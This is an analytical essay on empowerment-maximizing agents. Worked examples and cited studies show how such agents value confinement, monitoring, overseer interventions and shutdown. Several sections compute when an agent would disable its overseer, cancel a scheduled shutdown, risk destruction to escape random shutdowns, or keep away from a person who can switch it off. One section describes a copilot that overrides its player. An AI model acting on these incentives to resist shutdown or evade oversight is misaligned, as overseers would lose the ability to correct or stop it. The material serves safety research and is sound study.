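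A communication line counts toward empowerment only if what the agent sends affects what it later senses. Suppose the 5 by 5 room contains a screen and eight keys that work from any cell. Each key sends a different message to a computer outside, and one step later the screen shows the computer's reply to the last message. Including the blank screen shown before any message, the agent can produce nine displays in each of 25 cells. This gives 225 outcomes, or 7.81 bits, slightly more than in the open field.

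Cutting the outgoing line leaves the screen blank and brings the score back to 4.64 bits. Cutting the incoming line has the same effect, even if the computer still receives the messages and acts on them. A news feed that the agent could read but not influence would not raise the score either. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) states the general rule that sensing limits an agent's control over its observations. That control can grow because the agent reaches more states of the world, or because its sensors distinguish more of the states it already reaches.

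The agent can therefore rank these restrictions very differently from its operators. Operators who worry about what an agent might do to the outside world care most about the outgoing line, but an empowerment maximizer gives that line no value if the effects of its messages don't reach its sensors within the horizon.

### Opponents that take options away

If confinement lowers empowerment, an adversary trying to lower someone's empowerment might be expected to confine them. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, programmed computer-controlled characters in a dungeon game to raise their own three-step empowerment and reduce the player's. They also made a character's actions fail more often as its health declined, so that injuries would lower its empowerment even over three steps.

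In one set of trials, the two characters faced each other on a platform surrounded by lava. When the adversary could only move or wait, it moved close and blocked the player's way. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back to the platform. When it could also heal, it still pushed the player into the lava but healed the player just before death, leaving the player alive with too little health to get back. If the adversary's own empowerment counted for less, it let the player die.

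These characters trap the player, although none of them could build walls or lock doors. They leave the player alive only when they lack the means to kill or when a living player is useful to them. This matches the ranking in the grid example, because a trapped player keeps some empowerment and a dead one has none. Guckelsberger and colleagues attribute the healing to the adversary's own score, which includes its ability to control the player. Their study was exploratory and qualitative. The adversary also assumed that the player chose actions at random, so the trials provide little evidence about how an empowerment maximizer would try to escape.

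An agent can be confined without anyone being hostile to it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses an assistant that closes a passage, increasing its user's empowerment but reducing a bystander's. The paper proves that the bystander's total loss grows with how much more often the assistant closes passages than a reference assistant would, provided that each closure reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least some minimum amount and other changes do little to offset the loss.

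### An agent that has never been outside

Confinement reduces an agent's empowerment even if the agent has never sensed anything outside its room. Empowerment depends only on what the agent could do next, so an agent that has always lived in the sealed room and one brought in from the field both score 4.64 bits there. Both would score 7.79 bits in the field, so confinement lowers each score by 3.14 bits.

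The objection is stronger when applied to the agent's own estimate of its empowerment. Salge and colleagues distinguish actual empowerment, which depends on the agent's body and the world, from the approximation an agent computes from its model of the world. If the model includes nothing beyond the walls, or the agent's action set contains no way out, the estimate is 4.64 bits whether or not there is a door, so the agent has no reason to look for one. It will not explore out of curiosity either, because high empowerment in a poorly known environment is, as Salge and colleagues note, "perfectly satisfactory for the empowerment model".

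An agent with partial knowledge of the outside values it according to how well it can predict the effects of its actions there. Suppose its model gives equal probability to its controls working normally outside and to their all being reversed. Each planned route then leads to one of two opposite cells, which leaves 111 distinguishable outcomes, or 6.79 bits. This is a loss of one bit, but the agent still prefers the field. If the model instead gives the same forecast for every action outside, the field scores 0, the same as being switched off. The agent prefers the field only if its estimate for the field exceeds the 4.64 bits it has in the room. Salge and Polani therefore expect agents that are still learning to be averse at first to complex, unfamiliar surroundings. This aversion would fade as the model improved.

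The objection does hold for actual empowerment if the agent's sensor cannot tell locations outside the room apart. Suppose the position sensor works only in the room and reports "no signal" everywhere else. Opening a door adds one possible reading to the 25 available inside, which raises the score from 4.64 to 4.70 bits. More than ten steps beyond the door, every action sequence ends in "no signal" and the score is zero. A greedy agent with this sensor would stay close to the room even if the door stayed open.

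## The monitored agent

Monitoring leaves the agent running and free to move, but adds an overseer. The overseer may only observe, or may also intervene by blocking, replacing or ending the agent's actions. Observation alone does not reduce the empowerment that the agent maximizes, but interventions do if they change how the agent's actions affect its own later sensor readings. Random interventions reduce empowerment more than equally frequent ones that follow a fixed rule.

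### Why observation costs nothing

Adding a camera doesn't change an agent's empowerment, because empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its own sensor. The camera adds a second receiver, the overseer's screen, so a full description of the world gives the probability p(s, o | a) of sensor reading s and screen image o after action a. Summing over all possible images gives p(s | a), which is the same channel as before, with the same capacity. An agent with 16 equally reachable outcomes therefore has 4 bits of empowerment whether or not anyone is watching.

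The empowerment score thus contains no preference for privacy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, considering a human whose goal a robot cannot see, use a separate quantity for what an observer learns. They call it goal revelation: the mutual information between the hidden goal and the sequence of states that follows. They prove that it can never exceed empowerment. With 16 distinguishable outcomes, an observer can learn at most 4 bits about the goal, enough to identify one goal among 16. The agent has 4 bits of empowerment whether it behaves the same way for every goal, which reveals nothing, or differently for each, which may reveal all 4 bits. Concealing its goal therefore doesn't increase its empowerment, and a pure empowerment maximizer has no other goal to conceal.

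An agent that is indifferent to the camera may still cover it by chance. Suppose one of the agent's 16 actions covers the lens without otherwise affecting what it can do next. All 16 actions then lead to states worth 4 bits, so a greedy agent that breaks ties at random covers the lens about one step in 16.

The agent acquires a preference about the equipment only if the equipment becomes part of the channel. A camera on a heavy stand takes up floor space, like the fixed box on the grid, and so can reduce the number of outcomes the agent can reach. A lens cover can increase that number. If the agent can open or close the cover while also bringing about any of its 16 other outcomes, and can sense the cover's position, there are 32 outcomes. Its empowerment is then 5 bits instead of 4, so it prefers to keep the camera.

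An overseer who acts on what the screen shows also becomes part of the channel. The agent's action changes the image, the image changes the overseer's decision, and the decision changes what the agent senses next. Apart from the space the equipment takes up, monitoring reduces the agent's empowerment only through overseer responses that reach the agent's sensor within its horizon.

### Interventions that follow a rule

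The next few worked examples start from the same agent. It has a one-step horizon and 16 actions, each with its own outcome. One action is to do nothing. The overseer has forbidden four of the others, and the agent's model includes this rule.

Suppose first that the overseer vetoes the forbidden actions, so the agent does nothing instead. Five actions now have the same result, and 12 distinguishable outcomes remain. The score falls from 4 bits to log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits.

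Now suppose that the overseer responds to a forbidden action by switching the agent off, and that the agent's last reading is a "stopped" signal that nothing else produces. The four forbidden actions again share one result, but this result differs from the other 12, which makes 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits. The harsher response gives the agent a higher score because being stopped is a result the agent could bring about and notice, just as the option of jumping raised the score of the cliff edge.

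### Interventions at random

An overseer may also intervene without regard to what the agent does, for instance by making random spot checks. Suppose that in each step there is a 25% chance of a visible stop, whichever action the agent has taken. Communication engineers call this an erasure channel. Each signal either arrives intact or the receiver gets a mark showing that it was lost. The Rényi Institute's *Exercises to calculate channel capacity* derive a capacity of 2(1 − p) bits for such a channel with four inputs and a probability p of loss. The same derivation for N inputs gives

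(1 − p) log₂ N,

which is 0.75 × 4 = 3 bits for the monitored agent.

In the other random case, the overseer replaces the agent's outcome with one of the 16 picked at random, again with probability 0.25, and gives no sign of having done so. This is a noisy channel. The agent gets a perfectly ordinary reading that may have nothing to do with its action. One replacement in 16 happens to match the outcome that the agent's action would have had anyway, so the probability of a wrong outcome is ε = 0.25 × 15/16 = 0.234. Weidmann and Lechner (2009), in *A Fresh Look at Coding for q-ary Symmetric Channels*, give the capacity of this kind of channel, which for N outcomes is

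log₂ N − h(ε) − ε log₂(N − 1),

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability ε. With 16 outcomes this comes to 2.30 bits.

Both overseers intervene a quarter of the time, but the first lowers the agent's score by 1 bit and the second by 1.70 bits. The difference is visible in the two entropies from the score's definition, calculated with the agent choosing each action equally often.

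| | Visible stop | Unannounced replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the reading, H(S) | 3.81 bits | 4.00 bits |
| Uncertainty once the action is known, H(S \| A) | 0.81 bits | 1.70 bits |
| Empowerment | 3.00 bits | 2.30 bits |

With visible stops, once the action is known, the only uncertainty is whether the stop will come, which amounts to 0.81 bits. With unannounced replacements, it is also uncertain which of the 16 outcomes will replace the expected one, and the agent cannot fully trust any reading, even a correct one. If the overseer installs a lamp that the agent can see and that lights up at every replacement, the agent can disregard the readings that come with the light, and its score rises to 3 bits, the same as with visible stops. Not knowing when the overseer has intervened therefore lowers the agent's score by 0.70 bits. Weidmann and Lechner use the same difference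 when they design error-correcting codes, because a code needs less redundancy to repair a marked loss than an unmarked error.

The unannounced replacements reduce the agent's empowerment as much as visible stops in about 42% of steps would. The difference between visible stops and unannounced replacements is proportionally smaller for agents with more options. With about a million outcomes, or 20 bits, visible stops leave 15 bits and unannounced replacements leave 14.2. At this rate of intervention, the lack of a signal can never lower empowerment by more than 0.81 bits, because the lamp could carry no more information than that.

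Some silent interventions confuse the agent less. If the overseer randomly makes the agent do nothing in a quarter of all steps, the score is 2.93 bits, nearly as high as with visible stops. Under the best distribution over actions, the agent never chooses to do nothing, so whenever nothing happens, the overseer must have stepped in. This leaves an erasure channel with 15 inputs, which has a capacity of 0.75 × log₂ 15 ≈ 2.93 bits.

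The next table sets the random interventions beside the ones that follow a rule.

| What happens to the action | Four forbidden actions, every time | Any action, with probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A visible stop replaces it | 3.70 bits | 3.00 bits |
| Doing nothing replaces it | 3.58 bits | 2.93 bits |
| A random outcome replaces it, unannounced | 3.58 bits | 2.30 bits |

When the overseer follows a rule, the agent loses at most the four forbidden outcomes, whatever the overseer replaces them with, because it could keep to the other 12. Random intervention leaves it no safe set of actions.

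An overseer who misses some violations reduces the agent's empowerment less. If the overseer notices a forbidden action only half the time and then makes a visible stop, the four forbidden actions together count as much as two reliable ones. The agent then has the equivalent of 14 outcomes, or 3.81 bits, compared with 3.70 bits under an overseer who notices everything.

### The state after the stop

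Unlike these scores, the greedy rule accounts for what comes after a stop, because it compares next states and the off state is worth 0. Suppose a stop is permanent and every other outcome leaves the agent in a state like its present one, with the same overseer.

| Overseer | Score of the present state | Expected score of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 4.00 bits | 4.00 after any action |
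| Vetoes four actions | 3.58 bits | 3.58 after any action |
| Stops the agent after four actions | 3.70 bits | 3.70 after the other 12, 0 after these four |
| Stops the agent at random | 3.00 bits | 2.25 after any action |
| Replaces outcomes at random | 2.30 bits | 2.30 after any action |

The veto and the stop differ much more clearly in the right-hand column than in the scores. A vetoed action does the agent no harm, so it has no reason to avoid one, and it attempts a forbidden action in about a quarter of its steps. An action that triggers a stop leaves the agent with 0 bits of empowerment, so it never takes one, even though nobody has given it a penalty or a motive to obey.

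The two columns can rank the same pair of overseers in opposite orders. For example, suppose a greedy agent must choose between two doors, one leading to an overseer who stops agents at random and the other to an overseer who replaces outcomes at random. The agent looks one step ahead, compares 3.00 bits with 2.30, and chooses the first door. Behind that door, each action has an expected next score of 2.25 bits, because a quarter of the time it leads to permanent shutdown. Behind the second door, the agent would have had 2.30 bits at every step and no risk of shutdown. With a longer horizon, the repeated risk of shutdown would have lowered the first door's score before the agent chose.

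The same comparison gives the agent's incentive to get rid of its overseer. Suppose one permitted action also disables the overseer for good, restoring all 16 outcomes. The agent gains nothing by disabling an overseer who only watches. It gains 0.30 bits if the overseer stops it after forbidden actions, 0.42 bits if the overseer vetoes them, and 0.75 bits if the overseer stops it at random. In the random case, the attempt succeeds three times in four and leads to 0.75 × 4 = 3 bits instead of 2.25. A greedy agent takes any gain, however small, if nothing better is available. The size of the gain matters when disabling the overseer has a drawback, such as a chance of breaking the agent's own arm.

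### A robot that stops near people

Salge and Polani simulated a very simple overseer, a person who switches a robot off just by approaching it. The robot moves on a flat floor with obstacles, and a safety mechanism shuts it down whenever it comes within a fixed distance of the human. Within that distance, the robot's empowerment is zero.

They then computed the robot's empowerment at each position on the floor, using two different models of how the human might move over the next three steps. Each model used 2,000 random trajectories. In the second, more accurate model, the human headed toward the upper left. Everything else in the simulation stayed the same.

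With either model, the robot's empowerment was drastically lower near the human. The more accurate model moved the zone of zero empowerment and sharpened the boundary between high and low empowerment. Salge and Polani attribute the sharper boundary to the human adding less noise to the robot's channel. They also note that a robot could keep higher empowerment close to a predictable human by staying on the side that the human is moving away from.

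The erasure formula gives a rough picture of this sharpening. Suppose a robot has 4 bits of empowerment when undisturbed, and a vague model gives each of four neighbouring positions a 25% chance of being inside the shutdown zone. Each position then scores about 3 bits. A better model might show that one position is certain to be inside and the other three are safe, so the first drops to 0 bits and the others rise to 4. The average is still 3, but the robot can now distinguish the safe positions from the unsafe one. The formula is only approximate here because the simulated robot senses its position and gets no separate signal that it has been stopped.

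The simulation produces greyscale maps of scores for a single layout and a shutdown distance that the designers chose. It supports the prediction that a greedy robot would keep its distance from the person who can stop it, and more precisely as its model of that person improved. It cannot show whether the robot would interfere with the safety mechanism, because the simulated robot can only move. A game companion that Salge and Polani discuss avoided the player's line of fire for a similar reason, until its designers programmed it to trust the player.

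### The human's influence over the robot

Salge and Polani also mapped the human-to-robot transfer empowerment in the same scene, with a robot that senses its own position. This score was slightly higher in a ring around the human at the shutdown distance. A robot standing there keeps moving if the human steps back and freezes if the human steps forward, so the human's choice affects where the robot ends up.

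The ring lies exactly where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall. Salge and Polani attribute this to competition over a single variable, the robot's position. They call control over such a variable "a limited resource" because if one agent has all of it, the other has none. Even if two robots had identical bodies, sensors and safety mechanisms, one that maximized its own empowerment would leave the ring, while one that maximized the human's influence over it would stay within reach of the off switch.

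This kind of influence doesn't require a threat of shutdown. In a second simulation, the robot copied the human's movements whenever it had a clear line of sight. Transfer empowerment was then highest at a distance, in places where the robot could see the human and wasn't at risk of being shut down. A robot built to maximize transfer empowerment has a reason to stay in view of its overseer that it wouldn't have if it maximized only its own empowerment.

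*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of the trade-off. It defines an agent's plasticity as the degree to which its observations can shape its actions, and proves that this equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. It also proves that the total information the agent and environment exchange is the sum of the information flowing in each direction. For a given total, an agent that is influenced more by its environment therefore has less influence over it. The total can change, however, so more human influence need not always reduce the robot's. The result also covers only influence that passes through the agent's observations, such as an overseer's instructions, so it does not apply to a switch that cuts the motors directly.

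### Keeping away from unpredictable agents

The simulated robot had two reasons to avoid the human, who could switch it off and was hard to predict. An earlier experiment isolates the effect of unpredictability. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes two round agents on a flat plane that could collide and bounce off each other without damage. The first agent maximized its four-step empowerment and sensed its own position and velocity. The second agent started out heading toward the first and came in three versions. One turned at random, one always moved in a straight line, and one was fixed to the spot. The first agent's model included whatever could be known about the second.

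To estimate empowerment, the researchers ran each of 625 action sequences ten times from every starting position. The ten runs could differ only when the second agent moved randomly. Empowerment dropped substantially where a collision with this random agent was possible but not certain, and dropped much less in the same places when the second agent moved in a straight line or stayed fixed. Where the two agents already overlapped, contact could increase empowerment because the bounce gave the first agent extra speed and let it reach more places, especially if it could predict where the push would send it.

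The first agent's behaviour matched the scores. Most of its trajectories ended in a collision when the second agent moved in a straight line, because it had no reason to swerve, but only three did when the second agent moved at random. Salge and colleagues conclude that the loss came mainly from the other agent's unpredictability, not from the collision itself. They add that the result depends on the physics, since the agent would avoid all collisions if they broke its motors.

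This means that an empowerment maximizer has less reason to avoid a guard who walks the same round every hour than one who wanders, provided that both sometimes get in its way. Even an unannounced inspection leaves its empowerment unchanged if the guard only looks. As Salge and colleagues point out, unpredictability here depends on the agent's model, so a guard with completely regular habits is a source of noise to an agent that hasn't learned them. They suggest, but did not test, that an agent might gain in the long run by spending time near others and learning to predict them, although in the short run it does better to stay away.

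How much noise another agent causes also depends on its strength. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat each agent's actions as interference in the channels of the others. In a hypothetical case with a single continuous reading, capacity is ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise), where signal and noise are variances. With a signal of 15 and sensor noise of 1, the agent's capacity is 2 bits. An overseer who pushes the agent unpredictably, with a variance of 4, raises the noise to 5 and cuts the capacity to 1 bit. If the agent knew each push in advance, it could subtract the effect from its reading and would be back at 2 bits. Shah and colleagues simulated two agents joined by a tendon, each maximizing its own empowerment. The agents developed dominance hierarchies when one was stronger and cooperated when they were about equally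 strong. Neither was overseeing the other, so the result bears on monitoring only indirectly.

An overseer's predictability protects the agent's control from some interventions but not all. Suppose the agent and the overseer each have a switch for the same lamp, which lights if exactly one of them presses. If the overseer never presses, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. It also has 1 bit if the overseer always presses, because it can still choose whether the lamp is lit by doing the opposite of what it would otherwise do. If the overseer tosses a coin to decide, the agent has 0 bits. The agent also has 0 bits if the overseer waits for it to act and then presses only if the agent pressed. This overseer is perfectly predictable, but the lamp ends up off whatever the agent does.

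### Overseers who raise the score

By the same logic, an overseer adds to the agent's empowerment if the overseer's responses let the agent reach outcomes that it could not reach or tell apart alone. Suppose the agent with 16 outcomes also has four gestures that by themselves change nothing it can sense, and an overseer watches for them and answers each with a light of a different colour.

| How the overseer answers the gestures | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment |
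|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16 | 4.00 bits |
| With a light of random colour | 17 | 4.09 bits |
| With the right colour, three times in four | equivalent to 17.9 | 4.16 bits |
| With the right colour every time | 20 | 4.32 bits |

Without an overseer, the gestures would add no outcomes. If the overseer answers with a random colour, the agent can still tell that someone has responded, which adds one outcome. Reliable answers make each gesture a separate outcome, but they would add nothing if the overseer only commented on the 16 outcomes that the agent can already tell apart.

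Salge and Polani similarly argue, with the roles reversed, that a robot extends a human's influence if it always reacts to the same action in the same way. Which reaction goes with which action matters little. Designers can train for this responsiveness. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) biases learning toward policies that respond to what a partner does, using the capacity of the channel from one agent's action to the other agent's next action. A monitored agent would have reason to stay close to an overseer who responded in that way, if it could see the responses.

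Repair attracts the agent more strongly because it changes the agent's later states. Salge and Polani expect that a human who feeds, heals or repairs a robot would probably attract it, if the robot's model covers enough time for the benefit to appear. Without such a benefit, they expect the robot to drift away from people, since empowerment alone gives it no reason to seek them out.

The prospect of repair can outweigh a risk of shutdown. Suppose a damaged robot can reach only 4 outcomes, or 2 bits, and is one step from a workbench where an overseer either restores it to 16 outcomes, or 4 bits, or scraps it with probability p. The greedy robot compares its current 2 bits with an expected (1 − p) × 4 bits and goes to the bench if p is below one half. An undamaged robot already has 4 bits, so it would not accept any risk for a routine check-up.

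## How the planning horizon changes the valuation

An empowerment maximizer ignores everything beyond its horizon. Salge and colleagues note that with a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a room scores the same as one in an open field if the walls are a step away. Both can move in any direction or stay put, and the calculation ends before either could hit anything. With a longer horizon, confinement and small risks of shutdown affect the score more, and shutdowns further in the future begin to count. In a small world, a long horizon removes most of the agent's other preferences.

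### The sealed room from 1 to 100 steps

The sealed 5 by 5 room serves again as a worked example, with the agent at its centre.

| Horizon n | Cells in the open | Cells in the room | Score in the open | Score in the room | Share of bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0% |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 3.70 bits | 0% |
| 3 | 25 | 21 | 4.64 bits | 4.39 bits | 5% |
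| 4 | 41 | 25 | 5.36 bits | 4.64 bits | 13% |
| 10 | 221 | 25 | 7.79 bits | 4.64 bits | 40% |
| 100 | 20,201 | 25 | 14.30 bits | 4.64 bits | 68% |

In two steps the agent can reach a wall but has no step left for the wall to block, so the room doesn't lower its score. With three steps, the walls keep it from reaching the four cells that lie three steps away in a straight line. With four steps it can reach every cell in the room, so a longer horizon raises its score only in the open.

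The last column also gives the highest risk of immediate, permanent shutdown that a greedy agent would accept to stay out of the room. With a horizon of one or two steps, the agent accepts no risk because it is indifferent to the room. With three steps it accepts up to 5%, and with a hundred steps up to 68%. A longer horizon therefore brings the value the agent places on confinement closer to the value it places on shutdown.

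The size of the world determines how close the share lost gets to 100%. On an endless grid, the score in the open grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, so the share lost approaches 100%, though it reaches 90% only at a horizon of about seven million steps. In a world of 100 by 100 cells, the score in the open stops growing at 13.29 bits and the share lost levels off at 65%.

Changing the horizon can also reverse a ranking. In a corridor one cell wide and endless in both directions, the agent can reach 2n + 1 cells in n steps. With a ten-step horizon, it prefers the sealed room. With 12 steps, it can reach 25 cells in either place and is indifferent. From 13 steps on, it prefers the corridor.

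### A shutdown with a deadline

An agent whose horizon is too short can fail to prevent a shutdown that it could easily have prevented. Suppose operators will switch off the agent on the open grid at step 10, and its sensor will be blank from then on. Until step 6, the agent has an extra action whose only effect is to cancel the shutdown.

At each step t, the greedy rule scores the state the agent will be in at step t + 1. The score covers n further actions, so it depends on the sensor reading at step t + 1 + n. The shutdown affects the score only if that reading falls at step 10 or later.

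- **With n = 2**, the reading that matters at step 6 is the one at step 9. Cancelling leads to 3.70 bits and so does every other action, so the agent has no reason to cancel. At step 7 the blank reading comes within its horizon, one step too late.
- **With n = 3**, the reading that matters at step 6 is the one at step 10. Cancelling leads to 4.64 bits and every other action to 0, so the agent cancels.

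For a shutdown at step T that the agent can avert no later than step L, the same reasoning gives the condition

n ≥ T − L − 1.

If averting the shutdown takes several actions, L is the last step at which the agent can begin.

An agent with a longer horizon cancels the shutdown earlier. With n = 5, the shutdown first affects the scores at step 4. Cancelling at that step leads to 61 possible outcomes, or 5.93 bits. After any other action, the agent would have to use one of its next five moves to cancel, so it could reach only 41 cells. Ending with a blank sensor is one more possible outcome, which brings the total to 42, or 5.39 bits. The agent therefore cancels at step 4, two steps before it has to.

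The condition changes slightly if the sensor freezes on the last position instead of going blank. The agent's final moves before the shutdown still affect the reading, so a three-step agent at step 6 can reach 25 cells whether it cancels or not. The agent needs one more step of foresight, n ≥ T − L, to have a reason to cancel.

An agent with too short a horizon may still cancel by accident. The two-step agent is indifferent among six actions at each of steps 0 to 6, so if it picks at random, it has a 72% chance of cancelling at some point. It would never cancel if doing so lowered its score even slightly.

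The closest published counterpart to this calculation is the lava experiment, in which agents with a 15-step horizon barely reacted until the lava was near. Their horizon was less sharp than the one used here because the controller sampled 1,000 random sequences instead of checking them all. On the open grid, only one of the 30.5 billion possible 15-step sequences ends 15 cells due north, so a sample of 1,000 would almost never include it. Salge and colleagues point out that sampling gives the agent a somewhat variable horizon. The agent may not detect the loss of a place that few sequences reach, but it is likely to detect when something blocks a nearby place that many sequences reach.

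### When shutdown is certain

Once the two-step agent has missed its chance to cancel, it can still move three times, at steps 7, 8 and 9. Every available action leads to a state that scores 0, because the reading at the end of the horizon will be blank whatever the agent does. The greedy rule therefore gives it no preference among these actions, even if one leads into the sealed room or onto an off tile.

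A longer horizon makes this indifference begin earlier. If a shutdown at step T is certain, all actions score 0 from step T − n − 1 onward. An agent with a 100-step horizon that is certain to be shut down in 50 steps is already indifferent between all the actions it could take before then. An agent with a five-step horizon still prefers open floor for most of that time.

The agent is indifferent only if the shutdown is completely certain. Suppose the operators have a one-in-a-million chance of changing their minds, whatever state the agent is in. By the erasure formula, each score is then a millionth of what it would be without the shutdown, so the agent ranks states exactly as before. If entering the sealed room doubled the chance of a reprieve, an agent with a ten-step horizon would enter it, since 2 × 4.64 is more than 7.79. In practice, errors in the agent's estimates could easily hide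 such small differences.

It may seem odd to give the same score to an agent with many free moves left and to one that is already off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects more generally that n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and can give counterintuitive results about an agent's control over its future. For example, the measure does not properly capture an agent's ability to choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. The thesis suggests that the channel's output could perhaps be whole trajectories instead.

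*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines a generalized empowerment that can cover a series of later states as well as the final one. If empowerment counted every sensor reading, the readings at steps 8 and 9 would still depend on the agent's moves. With three moves left on the open grid, the agent could produce 25 distinguishable paths, or 4.64 bits. It would be indifferent only for its last two moves, however long its horizon. Any earlier indifference comes from reading the sensor only once, after the last action.

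The opposite problem arises when an agent's end is certain but lies beyond its horizon. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that an agent has lost its "integrity" once it is bound to enter a terminal state whatever its current policy. This loss does not affect the n-step score until the terminal state is within n steps. With a ten-step horizon, an agent that is certain to fail in 1,000 steps scores 7.79 bits on the open grid, the same as an agent that will run forever.

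### Small risks over many steps

Most agents face a risk of shutdown rather than a fixed shutdown date. In the next example, the agent on the open grid has a 1% chance of permanent shutdown at every step, whatever it does, and its sensor goes blank after a shutdown. The chance that it is still running after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, and its score is 0.99ⁿ times what it would be without the risk.

| Horizon n | Chance of still running | Score without the risk | Score with the risk |
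|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 7.79 bits | 7.04 bits |
| 100 | 37% | 14.30 bits | 5.24 bits |
| 200 | 13% | 16.29 bits | 2.18 bits |

A longer horizon lets the agent reach more cells, but it also gives the shutdown more opportunities to occur. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells, while the chance of survival shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With the shutdown risk included, the score therefore peaks at 8.05 bits at a horizon of 27 steps, then falls toward zero.

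The longer an agent's horizon, the greater the risk it would take to avoid being shut down. Suppose an overseer switches the agent off at random, on average once in a hundred steps, and the agent can disable the overseer in a single attempt that may destroy the agent immediately. With a ten-step horizon, the overseer is a minor threat, and the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of destruction is below about 10%. With longer horizons, the overseer becomes the main threat, and the limit rises to 63% at 100 steps and 87% at 200.

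The same arithmetic can make a long-horizon agent choose confinement. The sealed room scores 4.64 bits at all of these horizons if nothing can switch the agent off inside it. The agent prefers the risky field to the safe room at horizons up to 114 steps, and the room from 115 steps on. If the field carries no risk, a longer horizon only makes the room worse by comparison. Whether a long-horizon agent resists confinement or seeks it therefore depends on how dangerous the outside is in its model.

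### The flat landscape

In a bounded world, a long horizon can make nearly all states score the same. In the 10 by 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues used in 2005, scores ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits with a one-step horizon, so the worst cell scored 57% below the best. The gap shrank to 37% with five steps (3.46 to 5.52 bits) and 30% with ten (4.50 to 6.41 bits). Salge and colleagues add that with 100 steps the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

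Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because to an agent with unlimited knowledge and power, no part of the world stands out from the rest. In the legend of the Trojan War, the gods intervened through human fighters, whose knowledge and power were limited. By analogy, they argue that an empowerment map is informative only if the agent's actions or sensors are limited. How to choose suitable limits was an open question when they wrote.

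Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found the same effect in their own gridworld, where the 32-step map was almost uniform. They also trained agents to seek high empowerment at various horizons, then trained them further to reach particular goals. The first stage helped less when the horizon was very short or too long, and the best horizon appeared to depend on the environment. They therefore added up the scores for many horizons and gave the longer ones less weight, which is a form of discounting.

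However, empowerment is equal only among states from which the agent can reach every cell. In the 100-cell maze, the off state still scores 0. Suppose the maze contains a 5 by 5 room whose door locks behind the agent. An agent with a 100-step horizon scores 4.64 bits inside the room, compared with 6.64 outside, so it stays out. If the door doesn't lock, the room also scores 6.64 bits and the agent is indifferent to entering it. A three-step suspension doesn't lower the agent's score either, if the remaining 97 steps are enough to reach every cell.

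In a small world, an agent with a long horizon therefore penalizes permanent losses but not anything it can undo. It would also score the two rooms in the earlier example differently, because only one of them locked behind the agent.

### Hovering instead of landing

A Lunar Lander experiment in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020) has become a test case in arguments about the planning horizon. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues trained a computer copilot to help a player land a spacecraft in this simple game, using the game's own reward plus a term for the player's empowerment. With a moderate weight on empowerment, the copilot helped, mostly by keeping the craft stable. When the weight was too high, it overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go.

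Critics of empowerment as a goal for AI systems take this as a warning. People often want to make commitments that reduce their options, and an assistant that maximizes their empowerment might not let them. The reply is that hovering maximizes empowerment only over a short horizon. On a real mission, the fuel would run out, a crash would kill the crew, and a safe landing could be followed by years of activity on the ground. An agent that took this into account would land.

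The deadline condition lets us check part of this reply. Suppose the craft will run out of fuel and crash at step 20, and must begin its descent by step 15 to land safely. A greedy agent then needs a horizon of only four steps to begin in time, as long as a landed craft still has some options, but it might hover until the last moment. To land early, it would need a horizon long enough for the options on the ground to outnumber those in the air. The hovering therefore depends on the agent's model as well as its horizon. An agent whose model had no fuel limit and nothing to do on the ground would hover at any horizon.

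The game result comes from one copilot in a short game, so it does not show what a far-sighted agent would do. No experiment supports the reply either, and it leaves the choice of horizon open. Critics object that the copilot hovers when its horizon is short, and that an assistant with a very long horizon might never let its user spend money, because unspent money keeps more options open.

### How far ahead an agent can compute

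The number of action sequences limits the horizons researchers can use. An agent with five actions has 3,125 five-step sequences, about 9.8 million ten-step sequences and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ hundred-step sequences. Counting reachable cells avoids this problem in a small deterministic world. In a noisy world, researchers have to compare the probable results of different sequences, and Salge and colleagues write that this quickly becomes infeasible.

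This limit still applies in recent work. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated an agent on a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent lost energy at every step and could not move once it ran out. It could not see from a distance whether a source held food, so its state included its beliefs about both sources. An empowerment maximizer with a five-step horizon went to one source and explored only the area around it. The other source was eight steps away, and they attribute the agent's behaviour to its horizon. They did not try ten steps, which would have brought both sources within range, because of the computation required. Their method goes through every action sequence separately for each combination of position, energy and beliefs. There were about 94,000 combinations, so extending the horizon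 from five to ten steps would have raised the total from roughly 300 million sequences to more than 900 billion.

The length of each time step also matters. Jung and colleagues point out that when a simulation advances in steps of a hundredth of a second, even a short period contains many actions. For each experiment, they looked informally for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect, so their results show that a suitable horizon exists but give little evidence of how the same agents would behave with a different one.

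Several methods extend the horizon by giving up exactness:

- **Sampling** a fixed number of sequences makes the computing time grow only in proportion to the horizon. The block-world agents, with 12 actions, had about 15 quadrillion 15-step sequences to sample from. The estimates get worse as the horizon grows, because there are more outcomes to find.
- **Impoverished empowerment**, which Salge and colleagues describe, keeps only the short sequences that contribute most to the score and builds longer ones from their end points. If it discards the one sequence that would have averted a shutdown, the agent will treat the shutdown as unavoidable.
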